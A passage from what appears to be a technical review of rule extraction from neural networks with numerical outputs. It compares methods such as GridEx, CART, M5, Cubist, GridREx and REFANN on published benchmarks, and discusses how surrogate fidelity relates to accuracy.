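Sabbatini and colleagues compared ITER, GridEx and CART on six data sets, one of them artificial. They trained a network with one or two hidden layers on each data set. They measured fidelity as the R² of the rules' predictions against the network's outputs on test examples, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the network's average output. The counts for ITER include only boxes that contain training examples.

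| Data set | Inputs | ITER: rules | ITER: R² | GridEx: rules | GridEx: R² | CART: leaves | CART: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Power plant | 4 | 16 | 0.91 | 18 | 0.96 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Aerofoil noise | 5 | 64 | 0.55 | 38 | 0.76 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 25 | 0.92 | 13 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.99 |
| Gas turbine | 10 | 14 | 0.17 | 41 | 0.61 | 50 | 0.78 |
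| Wine quality | 11 | 11 | −0.12 | 12 | 0.46 | 15 | 0.71 |

ITER ranks last in every comparison. *ITER* reported that the method's rules performed well against CART, and they do reasonably well on the artificial data here. But on wine quality, its 11 rules match the network less closely than a single constant would. The wider strips may have contributed to this.

CART matches or beats GridEx on every data set. It needed more rules on four of them, the same number on the artificial data, and three fewer on the power plant data. GridEx compares worst on the wine data, where CART uses three more rules and reaches an R² of 0.71, against 0.46 for GridEx. It compares best on energy efficiency, where the R² of its 13 rules is within 0.01 of that of CART's 40. Even there, CART's additional rules roughly halve the average absolute difference from the network, from 1.23 to 0.59. A reader who wants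 an overview would probably still choose the 13 rules.

Sabbatini and colleagues argue that GridEx's shorter lists are more interpretable. Interpretability also depends on the length of each rule, and a box over ten inputs can have twenty limits. To keep the comparison fair, they capped the depth of each CART tree at twice the number of inputs, so that no path could contain more conditions than a box can.

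The depth cap cannot have determined the size of the trees. On the power-plant data it permits up to 256 leaves, but the tree had 15, so some other setting must have kept it small. The table therefore doesn't show how CART would have done with 13 leaves on energy efficiency, or GridEx with 50 boxes on the gas turbine. GridEx also benefited from using different cut-offs and thresholds for each of the five real data sets. A fair test would give both methods the same number of rules and plot fidelity against that number.

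Sabbatini and colleagues attribute CART's lead partly to its larger number of rules and partly to the constant outputs of ITER and GridEx, which turn a continuous output into steps. Constant outputs can't explain the lead, because CART's leaves give constants too (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods*). A likelier reason is that CART places each split where it reduces the error most, while GridEx cuts at equal distances.

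The 2021 paper is unclear about what CART learned from. It describes the tree as "trained on the same data", which could mean the true values, but it also calls CART one of "three extraction procedures", which suggests the network's outputs. The energy-efficiency scores also suggest that CART learned from the network's outputs. Against the true values, the network's R² is 0.87 and the tree's is 0.86, yet the tree's R² against the network is 0.99, so the tree shares nearly all of the network's errors. This isn't proof, because two models trained separately on noisy data can also share errors if both learn the same pattern and neither can predict the noise. The group's later software supports the same reading, since its CART extractor takes a trained model as input. If CART did learn from the true values, the result is worse for GridEx, because a tree that never saw the network's outputs matched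 them at least as well as a method designed to do so.

Bastani and colleagues compared trees of equal size and found that their extraction method had higher fidelity than both CART and born-again trees at every size they tried. It also beat rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of rules), which require the user to divide numerical inputs into ranges beforehand. The gap was especially large on cart-pole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues think this was because the ranges turned 4 inputs into 28, which made it easier for the rules to fit chance patterns in the sample.

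These results are consistent with the GridEx comparison. Like CART, Bastani and colleagues' method builds a tree and chooses its cuts based on the network's outputs, but it also draws new queries at every leaf. GridEx makes new queries too, but it performs worse than CART because it fixes its cuts in advance. The best-supported choice for constant rules is therefore a regression tree trained on the network's outputs, with realistic queries added wherever a leaf has too few.

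## Rules that predict with a linear formula

A linear rule can follow a slope that constant rules have to approximate in steps. In the ice-cream example from the previous section, the network's outputs were 10, 12 and 14 on three cooler days and 30, 32 and 34 on three warmer ones. CART's two constant rules were off by up to 2. Two linear rules match all six outputs exactly:

```
if temperature is below 20   then   5 + 0.5 × temperature
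otherwise                          19 + 0.5 × temperature
```

An exact match would take six constant rules, but each linear rule is longer. A linear formula over k inputs contains k + 1 numbers, so three linear rules over five inputs contain 18 numbers, not counting the limits of their boxes.

The coefficients are also easy to misread when inputs depend on each other. In the greenhouse, a linear rule fitted to relabelled training data could contain the network's own formula, 300x₁ − 200x₂, or 100x₁, or many others. Drawing the two readings separately worked badly for the tree of constant rules, but it would give a linear rule the network's formula and no error. This works only because the network is linear everywhere. If its output curved where the readings disagree, fitting those impossible pairs would make the formula less accurate on real days.

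Neighbouring formulas usually give different predictions at their border. At 20 degrees, the two ice-cream rules predict 15 and 29. Nobody queried the network between 18 and 22 degrees, so its own output may not jump there. With several inputs, the size of the jump between formulas also varies along the border.

Outside the queried range, a constant rule still predicts the same value, while a linear rule extrapolates along its slope. For example, at −20 degrees the first ice-cream rule predicts sales of −5. Quinlan (1992), in *Learning with Continuous Classes*, calls it an open question whether the ability to extrapolate is an advantage or a cause for concern.

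### Model trees

Quinlan's M5 algorithm builds a model tree, which has a linear formula at each leaf. He designed it to learn from data, but it can equally learn from a network's outputs. M5 first grows a tree as CART does, except that it chooses the split that most reduces the standard deviation of the outputs instead of the variance. It then fits a linear formula at every node, using only inputs that appear in the subtree below that node. A leaf of this first tree has no subtree, so its formula is a constant. Leaves have slopes only where M5 removes splits and uses their inputs in a formula instead.

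To decide which splits to remove, M5 estimates how large each formula's error would be on unseen examples:

estimated error = average absolute error × (n + v) / (n − v)

Here n is the number of examples at the node and v is the number of fitted numbers in the formula. With 20 examples and 10 fitted numbers, the factor is 3. M5 drops inputs from a formula if this lowers the estimated error. It then works up from the bottom of the tree, replacing a subtree with the formula at its top node wherever that formula has the lower estimated error.

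The penalty is meant for small, noisy data sets. With 10,000 queries, the penalty factor for a formula with ten numbers is only 1.002, so M5 removes splits only where a formula matches the network about as well as the subtree does. A user who wants a short surrogate has to limit the tree's size in some other way.

Finally, M5 smooths the predictions. It moves up from the leaf to the top of the tree, averaging the prediction so far with the formula at each node it passes:

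smoothed prediction = (n × prediction from below + k × prediction of this node's formula) / (n + k)

In this formula, n is the number of examples in the branch below, and k is normally 15. If a leaf with 45 examples predicts 100 and the formula above it predicts 80, the result is 95. Smoothing shrinks the jumps at borders because it pulls the predictions on both sides towards the same formula. Like the penalty, smoothing has almost no effect when every leaf has thousands of queries.

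Quinlan tested M5 on artificial data in which a two-valued input decides which of two linear formulas applies. CART had grown a tree with 13 leaves from 200 noisy examples, while M5 grew one with two. M5's squared error was 9.5% of the variance of the true values, compared with 16.6% when Quinlan allowed only constants at the leaves. This task is nearly ideal for linear formulas, but they also helped on real data. For car prices, the error was 16.1% with formulas and 27.6% with constants.

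M5's split criterion can miss the best split. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 0.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at the same rate. Two linear rules that meet at 0.5 would fit this output exactly, but splitting there doesn't reduce the standard deviation, because the outputs on each side are as spread out as the outputs overall. If the inputs are spread evenly, a split at 0.25 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.144 to 0.122, so M5 would prefer that split even though the output still has a peak to the right of it.

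Dancey wrote two versions of the extraction algorithm ExMT. Both relabel the training data with the network's outputs, add new queries and grow a model tree. ExMT(a) chooses splits by M5's criterion. ExMT(b) fits a linear formula on each side of every candidate split and chooses the split that leaves the smallest errors. ExMT(b) finds the peak, but it requires two regressions per candidate split.

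### Cubist

Cubist extends M5 by turning each path through the tree into a rule, then deleting or combining rules to simplify the list. CRAN's *Cubist Regresion Models*, a guide to the version for the R programming language, applies it to the sale prices of 2,344 houses in Ames, Iowa. Cubist produces 14 rules, which sounds readable, but their formulas contain 101 numbers. One rule, which covers 48 houses, predicts the logarithm of the price:

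−352.2 + 10.59 × latitude + 0.000362 × living area − 0.044 × year of sale

The −352.2 has no meaning on its own because it mostly offsets the large latitude term. In another rule, for recent houses with large basements, the predicted price falls as living area grows. That rule is based on only 35 houses, so it isn't good evidence that a bigger house is worth less.

The numbers of houses covered by the rules add up to 2,633, so some houses satisfy more than one rule. According to the guide, Cubist smooths as M5 does, so its predictions also use formulas from higher in the tree that the printed rules leave out. A weighted average of linear formulas is linear, so a program could print one combined formula per rule instead.

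Cubist can also average several rule sets and adjust each prediction towards similar training examples. With three rule sets and five neighbours, R² on the test houses rose from 0.82 to 0.85. For a surrogate, that small gain would not justify the loss of readability.

### GridREx: linear formulas in a grid

GridREx keeps the grid of GridEx but gives each box a linear formula. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors*, designed it for networks with numerical inputs and one numerical output. In each round, it cuts boxes, discards the empty ones and adds queries as GridEx does. The remaining steps use the linear formulas:

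1. Fit a linear formula in each box and compute its average absolute difference from the network's outputs there.
2. If this error is at most a threshold θ, the box is finished. Otherwise, cut it again in the next round.
3. Among the finished boxes, find the adjacent pair that a single formula fits best. Merge the pair if the error stays within θ, and repeat until no merger is possible.

Sabbatini and Calegari illustrate GridREx with two inputs and an error threshold of 1. The first round produces one empty box and three with errors of 0.93, 0.53 and 1.48. GridREx divides only the box with an error of 1.48 again, because the other two errors are below the threshold.

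For the network whose output rises evenly from 0 to 100, GridEx needed four rules to meet a threshold of 10. GridREx fits both halves perfectly and merges them into one rule. It also handles Dancey's example, because it measures how far the outputs lie from a line rather than how much they vary. However, if the peak were at 0.55, repeated halving would never cut exactly there. Sabbatini and Calegari acknowledge that equal cuts could cause problems on strongly asymmetrical data.

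The user has to choose the threshold, the number of rounds and the way of cutting. PEDRO, a companion program, searches for good values. It starts with up to 25 ways of cutting and tries each with different numbers of rounds. It sets θ to 0.9 times the network's own average error on the data, then raises it step by step. A higher threshold usually means fewer rules and a larger error, so PEDRO checks whether the exchange was worthwhile:

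improvement = 1 − r₂/r₁ + E₁/E₂

Here r₁ and E₁ are the number of rules and the error before the step, and r₂ and E₂ are their values after it. If a step reduces the rules from 10 to 6 and raises the error from 1.0 to 1.25, the result is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. PEDRO counts a result of 1 or less as a failure and stops after a set number of failures.

It then ranks the candidates by number of rules, by error, and by a score that combines the two, where lower is better:

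score = E × (2 × r × w, rounded up)

The user sets w, the importance of readability. If w is 0.5, the score is the error times the number of rules, so three rules with an error of 1.5 (score 4.5) beat six rules with an error of 0.8 (score 4.8). w affects the ranking only through rounding, because it otherwise multiplies every score equally. If w is 0.1, any number of rules from one to five rounds up to 1, so PEDRO picks the candidate with the lowest error among those. The length of the formulas doesn't affect the score.

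### GridREx on six data sets

Sabbatini and Calegari compared GridREx with three methods that use constant rules, on six data sets of 12,100 examples each. The errors below are average absolute differences from the network's outputs.

| Data set | Inputs | GridREx: rules | GridREx: error | ITER: rules | ITER: error | GridEx: rules | GridEx: error | CART: leaves | CART: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
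| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 76 | 7.2 | 5 | 14.6 | 4 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 | 20 | 4.3 | 5 | 14.7 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6.7 | 14 | 7.5 | 5 | 14.9 | 4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 21.9 | 83 | 21.4 | 5 | 28.3 | 4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 15 | 1.3 | 5 | 3.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

Linear rules get their best result on data set 1, where three linear rules match the network's predictions much more closely than 76 constant rules from ITER. Sabbatini and Calegari call GridREx the best method on all six data sets, but on data set 4 ITER matches the network slightly more closely, at least on the 90% of test examples that its rules cover.

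None of the methods does well on data set 4. The network has learned the task, since its error against the true values is only 1.5, but GridREx's four rules differ from the network's output by 21.9 on average and reach an R² of only 0.67. The network's output must change slope in more places than four linear formulas can match. On data set 5, all four methods have similar errors, and three constant rules do nearly as well as five linear ones. GridREx's R² against the network is only 0.19 on this data set, although the errors look small.

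The comparison favours GridREx by treating a linear rule as no harder to read than a constant one. Sabbatini and Calegari limited CART to four leaves so that all methods would be about equally readable. But with a single input, five linear rules contain 14 numbers (ten in their formulas and four limits between them), about as many as a tree with eight leaves, which contains 15 (eight constants and seven limits). They concede that eight leaves would do better than four, and that still larger trees come close to GridREx, but they give no figures. Some of GridREx's lead on the one-input data sets may therefore come from the cap, though on data set 1 the lead is probably too large for the cap to explain.

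Sabbatini and Calegari did not include M5 or Cubist, which also produce linear formulas and choose where to split. The results favor linear rules over constant ones on most of these tasks, but they don't show that a grid is a good way to find the regions.

### Whether the network is needed

GridREx can also learn directly from the true values, without the network. Sabbatini and Calegari tried this on the same six data sets. The errors in this table are average absolute differences from the true values.

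| Data set | Network | Rules extracted from the network | Rules learned directly from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The directly learned rules are about as accurate as the extracted ones, except on data set 6, where their error is nearly double. Their number is also the same, apart from one extra rule on data set 4. Sabbatini and Calegari therefore recommend learning rules directly from dense data, which saves the work of training and tuning a network. For sparse data, they recommend using a network, because it can label additional inputs.

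Dancey's experiments fit this advice. He compared M5 trained on the true values with the two versions of ExMT, using five data sets of 40 to 209 examples. The errors are root mean squared differences from the true values, and the sizes are average node counts.

| Data set | Examples | Network: error | M5: error | ExMT(a): error | ExMT(b): error | M5: size | ExMT(a): size | ExMT(b): size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
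| Bolt counting | 40 | 3.72 | 6.39 | 5.81 | 4.94 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Fish weight | 158 | 52.5 | 57.3 | 65.7 | 50.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 20.1 |
| Mammal sleep | 62 | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Vineyard yield | 52 | 2.56 | 3.82 | 2.62 | 2.54 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| Processor speed | 209 | 20.2 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 24.0 |

ExMT(b) is more accurate than direct learning on all five data sets, and ExMT(a) on four. Dancey chose data sets on which the network outperformed M5, so the results show how much extraction can help when the network is the better model, but not how often it is.

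ExMT(b)'s trees also match the network more closely than ExMT(a)'s, but they are much larger. On the sleep data, ExMT(a) reduced the network to a single formula that was as accurate as a tree with about 15 nodes. On the processor speed data, ExMT(a)'s smaller trees were more accurate. Part of ExMT(b)'s advantage elsewhere may come from the size of its trees rather than its better split criterion.

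These comparisons matter to someone who wants accurate rules and doesn't care where they come from. Understanding a particular network requires querying it, because rules learned from the data alone could be just as accurate but make different mistakes than the network does.

### REFANN: taking the formulas from the weights

A decompositional method can calculate where a network's output bends, whereas the methods so far have to search for those places. *Opening the Neural Network Black Box* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) introduced one such method, REFANN, for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum s of the inputs and applies tanh to it. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that is steep around 0 and flattens towards −1 and 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values.

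REFANN first removes hidden units and inputs that the network can do without. It then replaces each unit's curve with three line segments. The middle segment is the line through 0 with slope 1. Each outer segment touches the curve at s_max, the largest weighted sum in the training data, or at −s_max. The segments meet at −s₀ and s₀:

s₀ = (tanh(s_max) − d × s_max) / (1 − d), where d is the slope of the curve at s_max

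If s_max is 2, then s₀ is about 0.89. The approximation is worst at this point, where the segments give 0.89 and the curve gives 0.71.

Once each unit is on a known segment, its value is a linear formula, and so is the network's output. Each combination of segments therefore defines a region with its own rule, and REFANN calculates the rule's formula from the weights without fitting anything. It keeps only the regions that contain data.

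Access to the weights also allows a guaranteed bound on the error, which queries alone can't provide. The gap between the curve and the segments is below 0.24 when s is between −s_max and s_max. Within that range, the rules differ from the network by at most 0.24 times the sum of the absolute output weights, even on untested inputs. Adjacent segments meet, so the output doesn't jump at the borders between rules.

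Setiono and colleagues demonstrate REFANN on a network that predicts processor speed. Removing unnecessary parts left one of eight hidden units and four of six inputs, and REFANN produced two rules:

```
score = 3.00 × minimum memory + 2.69 × maximum memory
        + 258.10 × cache + 281.53 × maximum channels

if score is below 111,189   then     5.0 + 0.0036 × minimum memory + 0.0032 × maximum memory

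+ 0.3086 × cache + 0.3366 × maximum channels
otherwise                         −453.0 + 0.0159 × minimum memory + 0.0143 × maximum memory

+ 1.3662 × cache + 1.4903 × maximum channels
```

Each slope in the second formula is about 4.4 times the matching slope in the first, because both formulas come from the same hidden unit. In this network, speed therefore rises with a single score, and rises about 4.4 times as fast once the score passes a limit.

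The condition is an oblique split because it depends on a weighted sum of several inputs. To make such conditions easier to read, REFANN can use C4.5 to replace them with limits on single inputs. For a network that predicts fuel consumption, this replaced two oblique conditions with eight simpler ones and a default, and the average error stayed at 2.07. Inputs near a border are the most likely to end up in the wrong region, but the formulas on either side give nearly the same prediction there, so these mistakes add little error.

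The processor example is unusually favourable. Its rules had an average error of 13.0 on 21 test examples, but when Setiono and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten different splits of the same data, the average was 30.0, compared with 27.4 for the reduced networks. Across ten data sets, the rules' errors were 0% to 21% larger than the reduced networks' errors. In *Extraction of rules from artificial neural networks for nonlinear regression*, Setiono, Leow and Zurada (2002) tested a later version on 32 data sets. This version also gives each region a linear formula.

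REFANN was at least as accurate on all ten data sets as a published method that fits linear formulas in the leaves of a tree, but some of that method's results were extremely poor. On fuel consumption, its average error was 18.0, compared with 2.1 for REFANN and 2.3 for a tree that averages nearby examples in each leaf. A likely cause is that it fitted formulas to too few examples, which M5's penalty is meant to prevent.

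Dancey objects that REFANN depends on removing hidden units, which probably makes the network less accurate. In the 2000 experiments, removing units raised the average error by at most 3% and sometimes lowered it. The number of regions is a more serious limit, because H hidden units allow 3ᴴ combinations of segments (9 for two units, 243 for five and 6,561 for eight). Many combinations contain no data, but networks with about seven remaining units still yielded an average of 68 rules on the Boston house price data. Setiono and colleagues advise predicting with the network itself when the rules are numerous and much less accurate.

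With 64 hidden units, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations. A second hidden layer adds more, because the sums its units receive already bend wherever a first-layer unit does. REFANN is therefore most useful when a network can shrink to one or two hidden units without losing accuracy. For larger networks, a model tree fitted to queries has no such guarantee, but the user can choose how many rules it has.

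## Measuring fidelity when the output is a number

When the output is a number, a fidelity score has to summarise many differences of varying size between the network's outputs and the surrogate's. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same surrogates differently.

The table shows the outputs of the ice-cream network from the section on constant rules, next to those of two surrogates. Surrogate A is always 2 too high. Surrogate B is exact on five days and 6 too low on the hottest one.

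| Temperature (°C) | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 18 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| 22 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 26 | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| 30 | 34 | 36 | 28 |

If f(x) is the network's output and g(x) is the surrogate's, the usual measures are:

- mean absolute error (MAE): the average of |g(x) − f(x)|
- root mean squared error (RMSE): the square root of the average of (g(x) − f(x))²
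- R² against the network: 1 − (average of (g(x) − f(x))²) / (variance of f(x))
- maximum error: the largest |g(x) − f(x)|
- coverage: the share of inputs for which the surrogate has an output at all

| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| RMSE | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Maximum error | 2 | 6 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |

B has the lower MAE, but A does better on RMSE, R² and maximum error. Squaring turns B's single error into 36 and A's six errors into a total of 24. If an error of 6 costs the kiosk three times as much as an error of 2, MAE is the right measure. If one badly wrong day would ruin the stock, RMSE or the maximum error is more useful.

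Deleting the rule that B uses on the hottest day leaves B with zero error on the remaining days. Only the coverage, now 83%, shows that a rule is missing. For methods that leave some inputs uncovered, such as ITER, an error figure therefore means little without the coverage.

On the same inputs, R² and RMSE always rank surrogates in the same order, because R² divides every squared error by the same variance. R² has no units, so it allows comparisons between networks that predict different things. But it depends on how much the network's outputs vary. On the three cooler days alone, A's R² is −0.5, although A is still off by 2. R² can also make a match look closer than it is. With an R² of 0.96, the RMSE is still a fifth of the standard deviation of the network's outputs.

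For small decision trees, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each difference by the larger of the two outputs, ignoring signs, and subtracts the average from 1. This gives 0.90 for A and 0.97 for B. The score exaggerates differences near zero, since outputs of 0.01 and 0.02 count as 50% apart.

*Petal-X* (2024), a visual tool for explaining cardiovascular risk, uses linear surrogates for an established risk model called SCORE2. Its designers measured fidelity by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the outputs. Surrogate A would get a perfect score because it puts the six days in the right order. The designers decided separately what level of fidelity was sufficient. They accepted their surrogates because these followed SCORE2 slightly better than its graphical score charts did, with a correlation of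 0.964 against 0.949 in one comparison.

### Reducing a forecast to up or down

Other researchers had trained the exchange-rate network whose forecasts Craven reduced to "up" or "down". They used daily data from 1985 onwards and trained it to forecast the next day's change in the rate between the dollar and the German mark, scaled by how much the rate had recently been moving. Craven tested the extracted tree on the last 216 days.

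After its first split, the tree agreed with the network on nearly 80% of the test days, and further splits hardly improved on that. For comparison, Craven trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, a tree learner that uses m-of-n tests, directly on the data. He gave them either all 69 inputs or only the 20 that remained in the network after pruning.

| Predictor | Days with correct direction (%) | Internal nodes |
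|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8 | – |
| C4.5, all inputs | 52.8 | 103 |
| C4.5, 20 inputs | 54.6 | 53 |
| ID2-of-3+, all inputs | 59.3 | 78 |
| ID2-of-3+, 20 inputs | 57.4 | 103 |
| TREPAN | 60.6 | 5 |
| Network | 61.6 | – |

With so few test days, none of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant at the 5% level. The extracted tree is far smaller than the others, though its five tests contain 14 conditions.

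Craven then calculated what a trader would have earned by following each predictor, betting the full amount every day and paying a small charge for each change of direction. The tree's profits stayed close to the network's throughout the test period. The best of the directly trained trees earned about ten percentage points less.

He attributes this to most of the network's forecasts being close to zero, where a small change in the inputs can turn "up" into "down". The tree could not follow all these reversals, but it captured the regions where the network forecast a large movement. Forecasts of +0.1 from the network and −0.1 from a surrogate would count as a complete disagreement about direction even though they are nearly equal, while forecasts of +3 and +0.1 would count as agreement.

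The profit curves support this explanation only indirectly. Profit depends on how far the exchange rate moved, and it can move a long way on a day when the network forecast almost no change. On each of the roughly 43 days of disagreement, one predictor gained what the other lost, so similar profits mean these gains and losses nearly cancelled. The accuracies imply that the network was right on only about two more of those days than the tree. We would expect a nearly even split if the network's forecasts on those days were close to guesses, but some of the cancellation could also be luck. The average size of those forecasts would have been a more direct test.

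### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

The exchange-rate tree was almost as accurate as the network, even though the two disagreed on a fifth of the days. Zhou (2004) argues in *Rule Extraction* that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, the rules can't match both the network's answer and the correct one, so they lose either accuracy or fidelity.

Several researchers found that extracted rules were more accurate than the network they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's. Zhou also had to choose between fidelity and accuracy, with an extraction method that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another.

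Andrews and colleagues recommended judging rules by fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify examples the same way). Zhou would drop fidelity when the rules are meant to replace the network. He would drop accuracy when they are meant to explain it, because he considers it undesirable for explanatory rules to be more accurate than the network, since such rules don't show how the network works.

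The conflict between fidelity and accuracy is less absolute when outputs are numerical. Suppose the true value is 20 and the network outputs 30. Changing a surrogate's output from 40 to 30 brings it closer to both values. The goals conflict only between 20 and 30, where moving towards one value means moving away from the other. They coincide wherever the network is right, so for an accurate network the conflict affects only small differences.

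### How accurate a faithful linear surrogate can be

In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested how fidelity relates to accuracy in networks with numerical outputs. He fitted a linear formula to each network's outputs and called its R² against those outputs the linearity score. For comparison, he fitted another linear formula to the true values. The artificial data follow x sin(x) with added noise. The other data sets cover medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house values. All figures are R².

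| Data set | Network against data | Surrogate against network (linearity score) | Surrogate against data | Linear model trained on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.976 | −0.011 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Insurance | 0.867 | 0.919 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Concrete | 0.859 | 0.666 | 0.582 | 0.594 |
| California housing | 0.791 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.576 |

The artificial curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best line through it is flat and explains none of its variation. On the other three data sets, the surrogate follows the network to some degree but is no more accurate than the linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh concludes that high fidelity doesn't imply accuracy, and that the part of the network's function a line can't capture often carries the critical information. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Faithful to What?*, adds that high-fidelity surrogates sometimes do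 worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

The 2025 paper's discussion probably misstates the surrogate's R² against the insurance data. It gives 0.6659, well below the linear model's 0.78, but the paper's results table gives 0.7835, and five repeated runs averaged 0.7832 with hardly any variation. The lower figure looks like a copying error because it is identical to the linearity score for the concrete data.

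There is also a mathematical reason to doubt a gap that large. For each input x, let m(x) be the average of all the true values y that can occur with it. This function is the conditional mean, and a network trained to minimise squared error would ideally output exactly that. For any surrogate g:

average of (y − g(x))² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − g(x))²

The equation holds because y − m(x) averages zero at every x, which removes the cross term. The first average on the right doesn't depend on g. So if the network equals m, the line that best matches the network also best matches the data. The same is true of constant rules or any other form of surrogate.

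Any real gap between the two lines must therefore come from the network's error or from the fitting, for example because one sample was small. Only the part of the network's error that follows a linear trend in the inputs matters, since a line can't reproduce the rest. On the insurance data, a drop in R² from 0.78 to 0.67 would add squared error equal to about 12% of the variance of the costs, and the network's entire squared error is only 13% of that variance. For the network's error to cause this drop, nearly all of it would have to follow a linear trend, which ordinary training should have removed.

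For an ideal network, the equation also predicts how accurate the surrogate will be:

R² of surrogate against data = R² of network against data × linearity score

This gives 0.80 for insurance, 0.57 for concrete and 0.55 for housing, all within 0.02 of the values in the table, so the surrogates are about as accurate as expected from their fidelity.

Eshbaugh is right that a linear surrogate loses the network's advantage over a linear model, but this is true of any linear surrogate, because no line can be more accurate than the best line, however closely it matches the network. The insurance surrogate's fidelity of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. A linear model trained on the data alone would probably match the network about as well, because the two lines should be nearly the same. A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline, which is the fidelity of an equally simple model trained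 without using the network.

The argument assumes that people use the surrogate on the same kind of inputs it was fitted to. A formula fitted to houses across California could fail in the poorest districts even if its overall fidelity were high. Suppose the true values and the network's outputs both equal x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, and its RMSE is 0.075. For inputs below 0.2, its RMSE is 0.092, more than twice the range of the network's outputs there, which is 0 to 0.04. A line fitted to those inputs alone would have an RMSE of 0.003. The network makes no errors on any of these inputs, so anyone who judged the surrogate by the network's accuracy would miss the problem.

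### What fidelity guarantees about accuracy

Fidelity does limit how inaccurate a surrogate can be. On each input, the surrogate's error is the sum of two differences:

y − g(x) = (y − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x))

Think of the differences on n inputs as the coordinates of an arrow in n dimensions. The RMSE is the arrow's length divided by √n. Two arrows placed end to end can't reach further than their combined length, so:

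RMSE(data, surrogate) ≤ RMSE(data, network) + RMSE(network, surrogate)

All three errors must be computed on the same inputs. The inequality also holds for MAE and maximum error, but not for R². By the same reasoning, the surrogate's error is at least the difference between the two terms on the right.

These limits are narrow when one term is much larger than the other. For GridREx on data set 4 in the previous section, the two average errors were 1.5 and 21.9, so the rules' error against the data had to be between 20.4 and 23.4. Sabbatini and Calegari measured 22.1.

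When the two terms are similar, the guarantee is weak. On the insurance data, the network's RMSE is 0.36 standard deviations of the costs, and the surrogate's RMSE against the network is 0.29 standard deviations of the network's outputs. If those outputs vary no more than the costs do, the surrogate's RMSE against the data is at most 0.65 standard deviations of the costs, so its R² is at least 0.58. The measured R² is much higher, at 0.78, because the two kinds of error are largely unrelated and partly cancel, whereas the inequality also covers errors that always have the same sign.

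The inequality also helps in choosing a sufficient level of fidelity. Rules that meet PEDRO's starting threshold for GridREx can differ from the network by up to 0.9 times the network's average error, so their error can be up to 1.9 times the network's. If they differed by only a tenth of the network's error, their error could be at most 1.1 times the network's.

This makes fidelity useful even when the rules will replace the network, a case in which Zhou would ignore it. Measuring fidelity requires only inputs, whereas measuring accuracy also requires true values, which may be scarce or slow to arrive. If someone has already measured the network's error, fidelity on new, unlabelled inputs gives an upper limit on the surrogate's error, as long as the network is as accurate on those inputs as it was in the earlier test.

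### Attaching an error interval to each rule

A user can't tell from a single fidelity figure which rules to trust. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) address this for two-class networks by giving each leaf of an extracted tree a range for the probability that the network's prediction matches the leaf's.

The obvious estimate of a leaf's fidelity is the share of training examples in the leaf to which the network gives the leaf's class. This is usually too high, because the tree's splits were fitted to those same examples. Johansson and colleagues therefore set aside a third of the training data and used it to correct the estimates with Venn-Abers prediction. For each new input, this method twice fits a rising curve that converts the tree's raw estimates into probabilities, once with the network's output taken to be one class and once with it taken to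 be the other. The two probabilities for that input are the ends of the interval.

In one example, they extracted a tree from a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. Under one rule, a molecule with a low tendency to dissolve in fat doesn't block the enzyme, with an interval of 96% to 100%. Another leaf has an interval of 45% to 66%, which shows that the tree captures no clear pattern in the network's behaviour there.

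On 25 data sets, the uncorrected estimates of fidelity were too high by 6 percentage points on average, and by 19 points on the worst one. The corrected estimates were within 1 point on average. The measured fidelity lay inside the interval on every data set. Averaged over the data sets, the measured fidelity was 88.2% and the interval was 86.5% to 90.5%. These estimates are averages over many inputs, so they don't support the paper's claim that a user would know exactly how well the tree matches the network "for every instance".

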